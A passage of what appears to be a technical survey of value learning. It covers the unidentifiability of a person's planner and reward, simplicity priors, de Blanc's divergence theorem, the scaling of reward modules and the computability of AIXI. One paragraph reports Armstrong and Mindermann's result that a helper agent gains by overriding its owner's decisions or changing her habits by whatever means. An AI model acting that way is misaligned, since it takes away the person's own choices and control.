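Cohen replied that an agent can achieve goals in our world only to the extent that its model of the world is close to the truth, roughly as close as a typical person's. Bayesian reasoning over a large enough class of models also gets close to the truth. So if a proposal is unsafe when a Bayesian agent carries it out, any real agent built on the same proposal will either be incompetent or roughly approximate the Bayesian agent and, by default, share its fault. It therefore makes sense to look for faults in the idealised Bayesian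 agent, where they are easier to spot.

Shah answered that splitting an agent into goals, a world model and planning was the wrong way to divide it. When Cohen asked whether the argument would hold for proposals that make this split, such as inverse reinforcement learning, Shah said "plausibly" and saw nothing obviously wrong with the argument.

Cohen's argument has one clear gap when applied to the likelihood problem. A real learner that assumes the owner is noisily rational isn't approximating a Bayesian agent that considers every planner. Its designer has ruled out most planners, so it can reach a firm, though possibly wrong, conclusion where the ideal agent stays undecided. A learner can have this narrow view of people and still have an excellent model of the physical world.

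Cohen also pointed out that a Bayesian agent never becomes certain of a person's utility function if the evidence can't settle it. Shah asked why the agent would need to be certain of it if it was certain of the person's policy. An agent that only has to copy its owner wouldn't need to be, but a gardener that is supposed to do better than its owner, or to act in places where she never would, needs to know what she wants.

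### Many pairs for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the person's policy π perfectly and knows how the world works, so further observation would add nothing. The learner has to split the policy into a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. A pair fits if p(R) = π, that is, if the planner turns that reward function into the observed policy.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that returns π when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

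For an example with two actions, suppose the owner can spend a day digging or watering, and the weather is either mild or hot. She always digs. A neighbour would say that she wants vegetables, which need digging on mild days and watering on hot ones, and that on hot days she digs out of habit. Call this the neighbour's pair. Four other pairs fit her behaviour exactly as well:

| Pair | Planner | Reward on mild days (dig, water) | Reward on hot days (dig, water) | What a helper would do with this reward |
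|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's | takes the best action on mild days, digs on hot days | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | dig when mild, water when hot |
| Indifferent | digs whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | anything |
| Greedy | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | always dig |
| Anti-greedy | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | always water |
| Neighbour's, reversed | takes the worst action on mild days, digs on hot days | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | water when mild, dig when hot |

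Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. In the greedy pair, the owner wants to do exactly what she does, so she can never make a mistake. In the anti-greedy pair, everything she does is a mistake. The reversed pair is perhaps the most worrying, because it keeps all the detail in the neighbour's account of her but reverses every preference.

A cautious agent can't protect itself by looking for a policy that is tolerable under every candidate reward function. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward an agent gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about agents with a corrupted reward signal to show that, for any policy, some reward function gives the agent at least half the greatest possible regret. If an agent chooses once between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1, the greatest possible regret is 2.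 An agent that tosses a coin still has an expected regret of 1 if one action is worth 1 and the other −1.

### Why simplicity does not remove them

Results of this kind usually go away once the learner has a simplicity prior. For instance, the lookup tables with random rewards got very little weight because their programs were so long. But the prior does not penalise degenerate pairs in this way, because their programs are short.

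Any pair that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, because the learner can run the planner on the reward function. Running one program on another takes a fixed number of bits, say *c*. So for every pair that fits,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

In the other direction, it takes very little to build the greedy pair from the policy. Its reward program runs the policy on the current state, returns 1 if the result matches the action, and returns 0 otherwise. Its planner compares the rewards of the actions and takes the highest. These instructions have the same length whether the policy is "always dig" or the behaviour of a whole human life. Calling their length *c′*, we get

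$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c' \le K(p, R) + c + c'$$

The greedy pair's complexity is therefore within a constant of that of the simplest pair that fits. The anti-greedy pair adds only two minus signs, and the indifferent pair needs only the policy and a reward of zero. If the owner's full policy takes a billion bits and the extra instructions take a hundred, the degenerate pairs each take a billion and one hundred bits, and no pair that fits can take much less than a billion.

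A hundred bits can still change prior weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so a lot depends on the length of the neighbour's pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, which her policy alone doesn't determine. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair has to fix the size of each such bias, in effect by setting what the person would have paid without it. People also disagree about what is irrational, both between and within cultures, and some subjects change their minds when they hear an argument for the other answer. If all this adds 1,000 bits to the policy and the greedy pair adds only 100, the greedy pair has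 2⁹⁰⁰ times as much weight.

This part is a conjecture, and there is a reasonable case against it. The owner's behaviour came from a brain, and the shortest description of that behaviour may well store some goals and a way of pursuing them. In that case the sensible pair takes no more bits to describe than the policy. The greedy pair would have to contain the same goals and planning inside its copy of the policy, plus the extra instructions, so a learner with a universal prior would favour the sensible pair by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰ in this example. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it treats a constant number of bits as negligible, even though those bits affect the posterior under Bayes' rule.

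This reply is much weaker against the reversed pair. Negating both the planner and the reward function turns the sensible pair into the reversed one. As with a single goal and its opposite, their complexities therefore differ by only a few bits, and which pair is simpler depends on the universal machine. More observation can't change the odds between them, since both pairs predict the same behaviour.

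Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only long planners doesn't exclude the greedy pair, and penalising only long reward functions doesn't exclude the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still use the indifferent pair on half the states and the greedy pair on the other half.

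### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People still judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They propose finding a small set of such assumptions, building them into the learner, and having it learn the rest from data.

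In the garden example, a learner might assume that swearing expresses regret. On a hot evening the owner finds her tomatoes wilted and swears at the watering can. The neighbour takes this as good evidence that she wanted to water them and forgot. But swearing is also an action in her policy, so the greedy pair accounts for it by giving her a reward for swearing at watering cans. Her swearing is evidence that she wanted to water the tomatoes only for a learner that already connects swearing with regret.

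Sotala's proposal can be read as a larger assumption of the same kind. He distinguishes wanting something from liking it, since the two depend on different brain processes and one can occur without the other. He suggests that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward and that therefore carry a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. A value learner would first map what a person finds rewarding, then her concepts and the feelings attached to them. He gives more importance to liking than to wanting because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls that a preliminary conjecture, and no record of a person's choices could confirm it.

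Armstrong and Mindermann mention other work that starts from a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They warn that too strong an assumption is also dangerous, since a learner with the wrong model of a person can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

Even with the right assumptions, a problem remains if the agent can influence the person it serves. Suppose the gardener knows that the owner wants vegetables and that she digs on hot days out of habit. Her reward, as her module computes it, would be higher if the gardener took over her decisions or changed her habits, by whatever means. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent maximising an irrational person's reward function gains by overriding her policy, if only to turn her into a perfect maximiser of her own reward. They note that their formalism doesn't yet capture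 self-determination, so her wish to make her own mistakes would have to be part of the reward function.

### What more evidence can recover

If we assume that the person plans perfectly, we can infer almost everything about her rewards from her behaviour in varied environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it observes someone, and distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of units, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions would lead to different choices in some environment, but not in any observed so far.

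Suppose the owner likes vegetables best, then birds, then lawn. If vegetables are worth 1 and lawn is worth 0, birds are worth some unknown *x* in between. Choices between certain outcomes reveal only the order. To find *x*, the learner offers her either birds for certain or a gamble that brings vegetables with probability *q* and lawn otherwise. She takes the gamble if *q* is greater than *x*. If she refuses it at 0.5 and accepts it at 0.75 and at 0.625, *x* lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Each further question halves the interval, so ten questions in total narrow it to about a thousandth.

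Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can set up any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can remove the experimental ambiguity with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If its choice of environments is limited, the learner does nearly as well as possible by always picking the one that should be most informative next.

The learner often doesn't need to find the exact value of *x*. After three questions it knows that the owner would rather have birds for certain than a 40% chance of vegetables, because every value of *x* still in the interval implies that preference. It needs to know more only for gambles between 50% and 62.5%. The set of reward functions that fit the owner's answers can therefore be narrow enough to settle one decision but not another.

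No experiment can rule out a constant reward function, since someone who cares about nothing may do anything. Amin and Singh therefore do not require the learner to recognise such a person. Experiments also leave the units of reward unknown. Amin and Singh regard this as superficial, which is right for a single person with a known reward function, but the units matter for Dewey's agent, as the example with the Lawn scores showed.

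The procedure also assumes that the owner plans perfectly. An owner who had the opposite values and always chose what she valued least would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles, so new environments can't distinguish her from the original. If the owner merely overrates small probabilities, the learner will get a precise but wrong answer.

Looking inside a person's brain might help us infer their reward function when behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat Alice, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She might want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances from his confidence. These two reward functions are exact opposites here. If we could read the algorithm in her head, we might see whether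 it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. But we would need to correctly identify which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

Some values may never show up in a person's behaviour. Suppose the owner hopes that the hedgehogs under the shed survive the winter. She never sees them, and none of her usual jobs affects them, so she behaves the same whether she cares or not. An experimenter could offer her a choice that does affect them, as long as she believes the offer. Hibbard's agent could query its model of her about them, but in Hibbard's design the model rates her own recent experience, so the agent would also have to tell her about the hedgehogs.

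De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks this difficulty is very common, because people care about much more than they can show through their actions. He argues that a learner can fill the gaps by inferring some values from others. In his view, human values have a rational structure that simple utility functions have obscured. If the gardener knows that the owner grows currants to make jam, and makes jam because her sister loves it, it can guess that the owner would also welcome a plum tree if her sister likes plum jam, even though the owner has never planted or refused one.

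Sotala uses a legal example to show why the reasons behind a value matter. American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the Court did so because landowners lost little and travellers gained a great deal. A learner that had recorded the old preference without the reasons for it could not have reached that judgement.

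Inferring values from other values still needs a starting point, which comes from behaviour. If the gardener infers that the owner makes jam to annoy her sister, it will look for a plum tree with sour fruit.

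## Computing expected value under uncertainty about reward

Suppose the gardener has a good model of the owner's planner and a posterior over computable reward modules. It still has to use Dewey's formula to compute each action's average reward over modules and possible futures, then pick the action with the highest average. Every module halts on every history, but the average may still not exist. Even if it exists, there may be no program that finds the best action.

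### De Blanc's theorem

A short program can print an enormous number. Suppose a 50-bit program describes a world where currant bushes yield 10¹⁰⁰ berries, and the owner's module gives one point per berry. The program's weight is about 10⁻¹⁵, so it adds 10⁸⁵ points to the expected value of planting currants. A program a few bits longer could replace 10¹⁰⁰ with 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

In this way, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved, an unbounded utility function can ruin the expected value of every action. He models the environment as an unknown function *f* from whole numbers to whole numbers. The input is an action and the output is what happens. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, *k*. The theorem has three assumptions:

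- Every computable function that fits the results so far has positive probability.
- A program can calculate a positive lower bound on each such function's probability from the function's own program. The universal prior satisfies this, because a program of ℓ bits guarantees a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ).
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is never below some unbounded computable function. Every unbounded computable utility function satisfies this.

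The expected utility of *k* is then a series that does not converge:

$$\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

The proof uses a numbered list of all programs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints when given *k*, ignoring those that never halt. For any computable function *g*, B(n) is greater than g(n) for infinitely many *n*. Otherwise, one could write a program that computes an upper bound on its own output and then prints a larger number.

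Each program that prints a number *N* can be converted into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces all the known results, and on any new input it returns the first outcome whose utility has size at least *N*. This conversion is mechanical, so a program can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis. Let 1/g(n) be the smallest of the first *n* bounds. Since *g* is computable, B(n) exceeds g(n) infinitely often. Each time, some hypothesis has a utility of size at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/g(n), so its term in the series has size at least 1. The series has infinitely many such terms, so it can't converge.

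In his 2009 paper, de Blanc extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and compares policies. If a program can find histories with guaranteed utility above any given level, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find histories with guaranteed utility below any given level, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. More evidence doesn't fix this, because the environments that cause the problem reproduce everything the agent has seen, so Bayes' rule never lowers their weight.

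Comparing two actions hypothesis by hypothesis doesn't help either. Some programs give a huge utility to digging and none to currants, and others do the reverse, so the series of differences also fails to converge.

The forum post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* disputes the theorem. But its example restricts which worlds count as possible, and the theorem requires positive weight on every computable function that fits the data.

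A prior can avoid the theorem by violating the second assumption. Suppose the designer divides each hypothesis's usual weight by one plus the size of the largest utility that any available action would bring under it. Each term is then no larger than the usual weight, so the series converges. The theorem doesn't apply because no program can calculate lower bounds for these weights. A program that has printed nothing so far may be about to print a huge number, or it may never halt. But this prior makes a world less probable just because more is at stake in it, which is hard to defend as a belief.

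### Ways to avoid the divergence

The 2009 paper lists four changes that could avoid the result. The agent could consider fewer environments, its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, or its utility function could be uncomputable. De Blanc suggests that the simplest change may be to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges.

His example of an uncomputable utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives. This is unbounded, but it has a finite expected value under the prior in his paper, which gives program number *i* a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. Under the universal prior, which is based on program length, the expected value is infinite. Some worlds show the agent one number and then only zeros. The worlds whose number has *j* binary digits have a total weight of at least a constant times 1/j², and about half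 or more of these numbers have a complexity close to *j* or above. These worlds therefore add at least a constant times 1/j to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite.

Bounding an unbounded module changes how it ranks gambles. Suppose a module counts currants, and the designer replaces a count of *N* with *N*/(*N* + 100). The new module assigns 0.5 to a guaranteed 100 currants and an expected 0.375 to an even chance of 300 or none, so it ranks the guaranteed 100 higher. The original module ranks the gamble higher because it yields 150 currants on average.

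The designer doesn't always have to impose a bound. With finitely many possible actions and observations, computable modules are bounded if histories are infinite, as shown earlier, or if all histories have the same length. A lower semicomputable module can be unbounded even on these infinite histories. Suppose the owner enjoys waiting for a kingfisher, and her module returns the number of turns before the first one arrives, or 0 if none ever does. The 2009 theorem covers this module while the gardener is still waiting for the first kingfisher.

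A value learner faces a further problem because it also averages over modules. The theorem also applies when *f* is an unknown reward module, *k* is a history and the utility is the reward. If the hypothesis class contains every computable module with whole-number rewards, and the prior meets the second assumption, the expected reward diverges for any history whose reward the agent has not observed, even if the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to. The class contains Harvest, a million times Harvest, and Harvest multiplied by any other number that a short program can print. Even if each of these modules is bounded, no single bound covers them all. The designer therefore needs a **common bound**, such as rewards between 0 and 1 for every module.

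### The scale of each module

Scale is a problem even with only three modules. In the earlier example, multiplying Lawn's scores by twenty made the gardener plant currants, even though Lawn's weight after one Saturday of compost was only 0.04. Any factor above about seven would have been enough. With a factor of 1,000, the currants have an expected value of 339.3, compared with 8.33 for the vegetable beds.

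Weight and scale affect the average only through their product, so multiplying Lawn's scores by 1,000 has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its weight by 1,000. Evidence can overcome this effect; with the same likelihoods as before, three more Saturdays of compost would put the beds ahead again. Without evidence that distinguishes the modules, the scale the designer happened to use permanently affects the choice.

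Behaviour provides some evidence about scale if the learner assumes the exponential model of choice. Lawn originally scored composting 2.2 points below mowing, which gave composting a probability of 0.1. Multiplying Lawn's rewards by 1,000 widens the gap to 2,200 points, so a single Saturday of composting practically rules the module out. But a planner that divides all rewards by 1,000 before choosing would bring the probability back to 0.1. The learner therefore measures how reliably the owner acts on her preferences, not how a point of Lawn compares with a point of Harvest.

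Leike and Hutter (2017) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that, for an agent with a single reward function, rescaling rewards and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as long as the environment is certain to continue. In a mixture of reward modules, adding a constant to one module is still harmless because it raises every action's value equally, but multiplying one module by a constant can change which action is best.

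The designer can try to put the modules on a common scale, but different methods lead to different choices. We can compare the methods by adding a third option, covering the whole garden with gravel, to which Harvest gives −30, Wildlife 3 and Lawn −8. All three modules rank gravel last. We also suppose that, over all possible histories, Harvest ranges from −40 to 60, Wildlife from 0 to 10 and Lawn from −10 to 10, and that their standard deviations over ordinary seasons are 5, 2 and 4, respectively.

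| Method | Beds | Currants | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 8.33 | 6.29 | beds |
| Worst available option = 0, best = 1, without gravel | 0.75 | 0.25 | beds |
| The same, with gravel available | 0.82 | 0.93 | currants |
| Worst possible history = 0, best = 1 | 0.48 | 0.53 | currants |
| Scores divided by standard deviation | 1.92 | 1.71 | beds |

Scaling by the available options makes the choice depend on options that nobody would take. Gravel scores so low on Harvest that the difference between beds and currants is only a tenth of Harvest's range.

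**Scaling by all possible histories** avoids this and gives every module the same bound. But a module with one extreme outcome, such as a catastrophic blight, loses most of its influence on everyday decisions. The extremes can also be hard to find. A program can calculate them to any precision when histories are infinite and there are finitely many possible observations, by checking every opening of a sufficient length. If histories are finite but can be any length, a longer one might always score higher, and in general no program can rule that out.

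**Dividing by the standard deviation** reduces the effect of rare extremes when scores are widely spread, but the designer has to choose a distribution of histories, and the method doesn't guarantee a common bound. For example, a module that gives 1 to one season in a million and 0 to the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so dividing by it raises the rare reward to about 1,000.

Evidence about which module the owner has cannot show which scaling method is right. For a class of all computable modules, scaling by all possible histories seems best, because it provides the common bound and doesn't change when a new option appears. But choosing it is still a decision about how much each possible owner's wishes should count.

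### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Normalising the modules doesn't deal with programs that stop producing output. AIXI's environment hypotheses include programs that print a few observations and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to only 0.9, for example. Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing 0.1.

On the first interpretation, the missing 0.1 is the chance that the interaction ends, called **death**, and the designer has to assign a utility to histories that stop early. On the second, it represents **ignorance**: the history continues, but the hypothesis does not specify how, so the missing 0.1 could belong to any continuation. A set of probability distributions then fits the hypothesis, and the agent needs a rule for choosing actions given that set.

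The rule that Wyeth and Hutter study is the Choquet integral, which in this setting assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation. Suppose a hypothesis predicts a good season, worth 10, with probability 0.6 and a poor one, worth 4, with probability 0.3. If the worst possible season is worth 2, the Choquet integral is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 2 = 7.4$$

We can also calculate the value level by level. Utility is certain to reach 2, which contributes 2 × 1. The guaranteed probability of reaching the levels between 2 and 4 is 0.9, which adds 2 × 0.9. For the levels between 4 and 10 it is 0.6, which adds 6 × 0.6. The total is again 7.4. On the death reading, the value depends on the utility the designer assigns to a season that stops early. The value is 7.2 if that utility is 0 and 7.7 if it is 5.

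The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent receives a reward of 1 or 2 each turn, depending on its action, and the reward on turn *t* is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Each time the agent goes for the 2, there is a probability of one half that no further observation or reward arrives. Always taking the 1 has a value of 1. On the death reading, always going for the 2 has a value of only 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the agent is sure of at least 1 per turn, and the chance of extra reward raises the value to 4/3. Always taking the 1 is therefore better on the death reading but worse on the ignorance reading, even though the ignorance reading uses the Choquet integral, which is a worst-case rule.

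For a discounted sum of rewards, the readings agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives 0 forever and adds nothing to the sum, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability matches the real chance of death, but they say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

Their general version of AIXI needs a continuous utility function to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In their example of what can go wrong without one, the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action in turn *t*. Waiting another turn always increases the reward, but waiting forever brings none, so no policy is optimal.

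The best achievable Choquet value is provably lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, and the environment is lower semicomputable. Roughly, as a program searches through the hypotheses, each new piece of probability it finds can only raise the estimate. The result can fail on the death reading if rewards are negative, because newly found probability can then lower the estimate.

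The gain is limited because the agent must still compare values it can only approximate from below, and because updating on evidence often destroys lower semicomputability. Wyeth and Hutter partly avoid the second problem by omitting the division in Bayes' rule, since that division affects all actions equally.

### How far the best policy is from computable

Leike and Hutter work out how hard it is to find an optimal policy for discounted rewards between 0 and 1. They also consider ε-optimal policies, whose value is always within a chosen margin ε of the best possible.

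| Agent | Environment | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | known, computable and certain to continue | limit computable | computable |
| AINU | known, but only lower semicomputable | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI | unknown, with a universal prior | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |

The entries are upper bounds on difficulty, and the first row also assumes a computable discount. For some lower semicomputable environments, the optimal policy is provably not limit computable without an oracle. For AIXI, the optimal policy is provably uncomputable for every universal machine, and for some machines even ε-optimal policies are provably uncomputable.

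The proof that AIXI isn't computable is by contradiction. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could simulate it and create an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows that policy, and 1 forever after it does anything else. This environment would be computable, so it would have positive weight in AIXI's prior. In this environment, AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from following its policy, and eventually the chance of getting 1 forever would make deviating worth more. AIXI would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

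Optimal policies are harder to find than ε-optimal ones because when two actions have equal values, approximating those values may never reveal the tie. If the gardener accepts a loss of up to 0.01, it can estimate the values of digging and currants to within 0.005 and choose the action with the higher estimate. AIXI can't tell when its estimates are that accurate, so even its ε-optimal policies are only limit computable.

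How the agent treats missing probability also matters. Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the interaction, while another gives 0.01 and continues forever with no further reward, this agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter show that this definition also makes policies harder to compute, and that even ε-optimal policies are not always limit computable. The results in the table are for a corrected definition that counts every reward received.

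If the lifetime is fixed at *m* turns, an optimal policy is trivially computable. As Leike and Hutter point out in their earlier conference paper, there are only finitely many different policies for the first *m* turns, so a program can print an optimal one as a finite table. Writing a single program that finds such a table for every *m* is hard.

### Separating the obstacles

Removing the programs that never halt shows which obstacles come from the prior. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, writes the environments in a language whose programs always terminate. Rewards are bounded fractions, and the agent looks ahead a finite number of turns. The value of each action is then computable to any precision, even with infinitely many hypotheses of unlimited length. The only step that can run forever is choosing between exactly equal values. Katayama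 avoids this by adding small random amounts to the prior weights, so that exact ties have probability zero.

The same approach works for reward modules. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer can calculate the total prior weight of the modules the gardener hasn't examined. The gardener can stop once that weight is below 0.01, because the remaining modules can change the prior average by less than 0.01. After observing evidence, the gardener has to divide by the total probability of that evidence, so it needs to examine more modules to reach the same precision. Without a common bound on rewards, the modules it left out could still dominate the average.

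| Obstacle | Source | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected value diverges | unbounded rewards, under a prior that gives every program enough weight | a common bound |
| An improbable module controls the choice | the scale of the reward modules | a scale chosen by the designer |
| No policy is best | a discontinuous reward module | a continuous module, if actions and observations are finite in number |
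| Values are only limit computable | programs in the environment prior that may stop answering | a language whose programs always halt |
| The choice between equal values never settles | exact maximisation | a small tolerated loss, or random prior weights |

The fourth obstacle reappears if the prior over modules includes programs that may never return a reward, even if every environment program halts. Writing the modules in a language whose programs always halt avoids the obstacle, but by the diagonal argument, every such language leaves out some computable modules.

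## Values that no program computes, and wider classes that hold them

Some modules are missing from a value learner's class because their programs take too long to run, and others because no program computes them. On infinite histories, the wish that a kingfisher visit the garden at least once is an example of an uncomputable module. If the owner's module is uncomputable, realisability fails for every class of computable modules.

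### Demski's three premises

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues against the restriction to computable values in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). His target is a view that he calls reductive utility, which has three premises:

1. An agent's beliefs are about worlds, and a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. The agent's preferences are a function that gives each world a number.
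3. A program can compute that function to any requested precision.

The first premise, which comes from physics, is that basic facts, such as the positions of particles, together determine everything else. The second implies that these physical facts also determine all facts about value. If the owner cares about beauty and the world consists of quarks, her utility function has to depend on which arrangements of quarks are beautiful. The usual reason for the third premise is that an agent has to use its utility function in calculations, and it is hard to see how it could use one that it can't evaluate.

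Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man. He says in the comments that he wrote the essay in response to another alignment researcher's remark, which was roughly that uncomputable human values would make no sense unless the brain was uncomputable too.

A learner whose modules score histories doesn't need the first premise, because a history is only the agent's own record. It accepts the other two, with histories in place of worlds. Demski thinks an agent can reject all three and still be a good Bayesian, and he aims his main example at the third.

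### The button

An agent can choose any day to press a button. Pressing is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing is worth −10. We can write a history as a string such as 0000001…, where the 1 marks the day of the press. As with the kingfisher module, a program that reads endless zeros can never stop and return −10, because a 1 might still follow.

Whether the agent ever presses a button depends on its own choices, unlike whether a kingfisher visits. Reading its own source code may not help the agent predict a press, since predicting whether a program will ever press a button can be as hard as the halting problem.

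One commenter thinks Demski chose a bad description of the world. If the only possible worlds were "pressed at some point" and "never pressed", the utility function would be trivial to compute. Demski answers that the agent can't observe which of these is true, only whether someone pressed the button today. Another commenter asks in what sense the world of endless zeros is infinite. Demski grants that a different description could make that world short. The description could begin with 1 for "pressed at some point" or 0 for "never", followed by the daily record. But then a 1 followed by endless zeros would describe no world. He challenges the commenter to find a description language that makes the button's value computable, covers every world and has no invalid strings.

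No such language exists if a program must also be able to read the daily record from the description. If one existed, a program could work out whether the button is ever pressed and, if so, search for the day and print it. This program would halt on every infinite string. As shown earlier for infinite histories, such a program reads at most some fixed number of symbols, so it can print only finitely many different days. Worlds with a later press would have no description.

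### Why an agent may never press it

An agent can have a computable expected utility even when the utility of a complete history is uncomputable. In Demski's example, the agent assigns probability 2^(−(t+1)) to pressing the button on day *t*, for *t* = 1, 2, 3, …, and probability ½ to never pressing it. After *n* days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

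| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −6.0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −9.4 |
| 10 | 0.001 | −9.98 |

Pressing the button today is worth 10, so this agent presses it immediately.

The problem gets harder when delay has some benefit. Suppose waiting is worth ½ on the first day, ¼ on the second, and so on. Pressing the button after *t* days of waiting is then worth 11 − 2⁻ᵗ, and never pressing it is worth −9. Waiting one more day and then pressing is always better than pressing now, so no policy is best.

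The agent's actions may then depend on its forecast of its own behaviour. Suppose it expects to press the button on any given day with probability ½, and therefore assigns probability zero to never pressing it. After any number of idle days, it is still certain that it will press the button eventually. Each day, waiting looks better than pressing, so the agent never presses. Its observations never contradict its forecast, because an idle day is evidence only about that day.

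A small doubt would prevent this. If the agent started with a one-in-a-million probability of never pressing the button, that probability would roughly double with each idle day, and the agent would press it after eight days.

### A probability that no program computes

A reviewer commenting under Demski's essay objects that his prior is unusually convenient and proposes another process. Coin tosses generate a random program for a prefix-free machine, and the button is pressed on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps.

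A program can compute the probability of a press on any given day, because the machine can read at most *n* bits in *n* steps, which leaves finitely many cases to check. The probability that the button is *ever* pressed is the total weight of all the programs that halt. This number is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and no program can compute it.

A program that computed Ω to any precision would solve the halting problem. Suppose we knew that Ω was between 0.625 and 0.75. We could run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that halt, until the total reached 0.625. Any three-bit program still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add its weight of 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75. With more digits of Ω, we could determine in the same way whether longer programs halt.

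The expected utility of this process is 20Ω − 10, which is lower semicomputable but not computable. The process is computable, so a universal prior over environments gives it positive weight. An agent with such a prior isn't guaranteed to have the convenient kind of beliefs in Demski's example.

The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, given how much remains unknown about the computable ones. Another objection in the comments is that discontinuous functions seem poorly motivated and can leave an agent without an optimal policy. Demski replies that he wants to allow every preference that is not self-defeating, to avoid excluding any human preferences. He would settle for a limit on the agent's losses instead of an optimal policy. That is a reasonable aim, but he says he has not shown that such guarantees can be found.

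### A learner whose class leaves out the truth

Suppose the owner's true module is the button module, which has no deadline. The gardener considers only modules with a deadline. For each *k* = 1, 2, 3, …, module *k* has weight 2⁻ᵏ and gives 10 if the button is pressed by day *k* and −10 otherwise. Each module *k* is computable, since a program only has to read the first *k* days.

The gardener now learns that a press on day *m* was good. This rules out every deadline before *m*, and the weight that remains is

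$$\sum_{k \ge m} 2^{-k} = 2^{-(m-1)}$$

Module *m* has a weight of 2⁻ᵐ, half of that. The gardener therefore gives a probability of ½ to day *m* + 1 being too late, for every *m*. It values a press on day *m* + 1 at 0 and a press on day *m* at 10, so it would give up any benefit worth less than 10 to avoid one day's delay, even though the delay loses no value under the owner's true module.

The figure depends on the prior. If module *k* has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the modules from *m* onwards have a total weight of 1/*m*, and the probability that one more day is too late falls to 1/(m+1). But the probability that waiting until day 2*m* is too late is still ½. The gardener eventually gets any particular day right, once it has learned that a later press was good, but it never gets all days right at once.

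A larger class of computable modules can make the error worse. Add a module that gives 10 to every history, whether or not anyone presses the button. Its program is very short, so any universal prior includes it. Suppose it has a weight of 0.001 and the modules with deadlines share the other 0.999, in the original proportions. After a good press on day 20, its posterior weight is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 2^{-19}} \approx 0.998$$

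The gardener is now almost certain that the button doesn't matter. The added module agrees with the owner on every history that includes a press and is wrong only about the history without one, which nobody can observe to the end. The gardener used to be too hasty, but now it would never press the button in exchange for any benefit above about 0.04.

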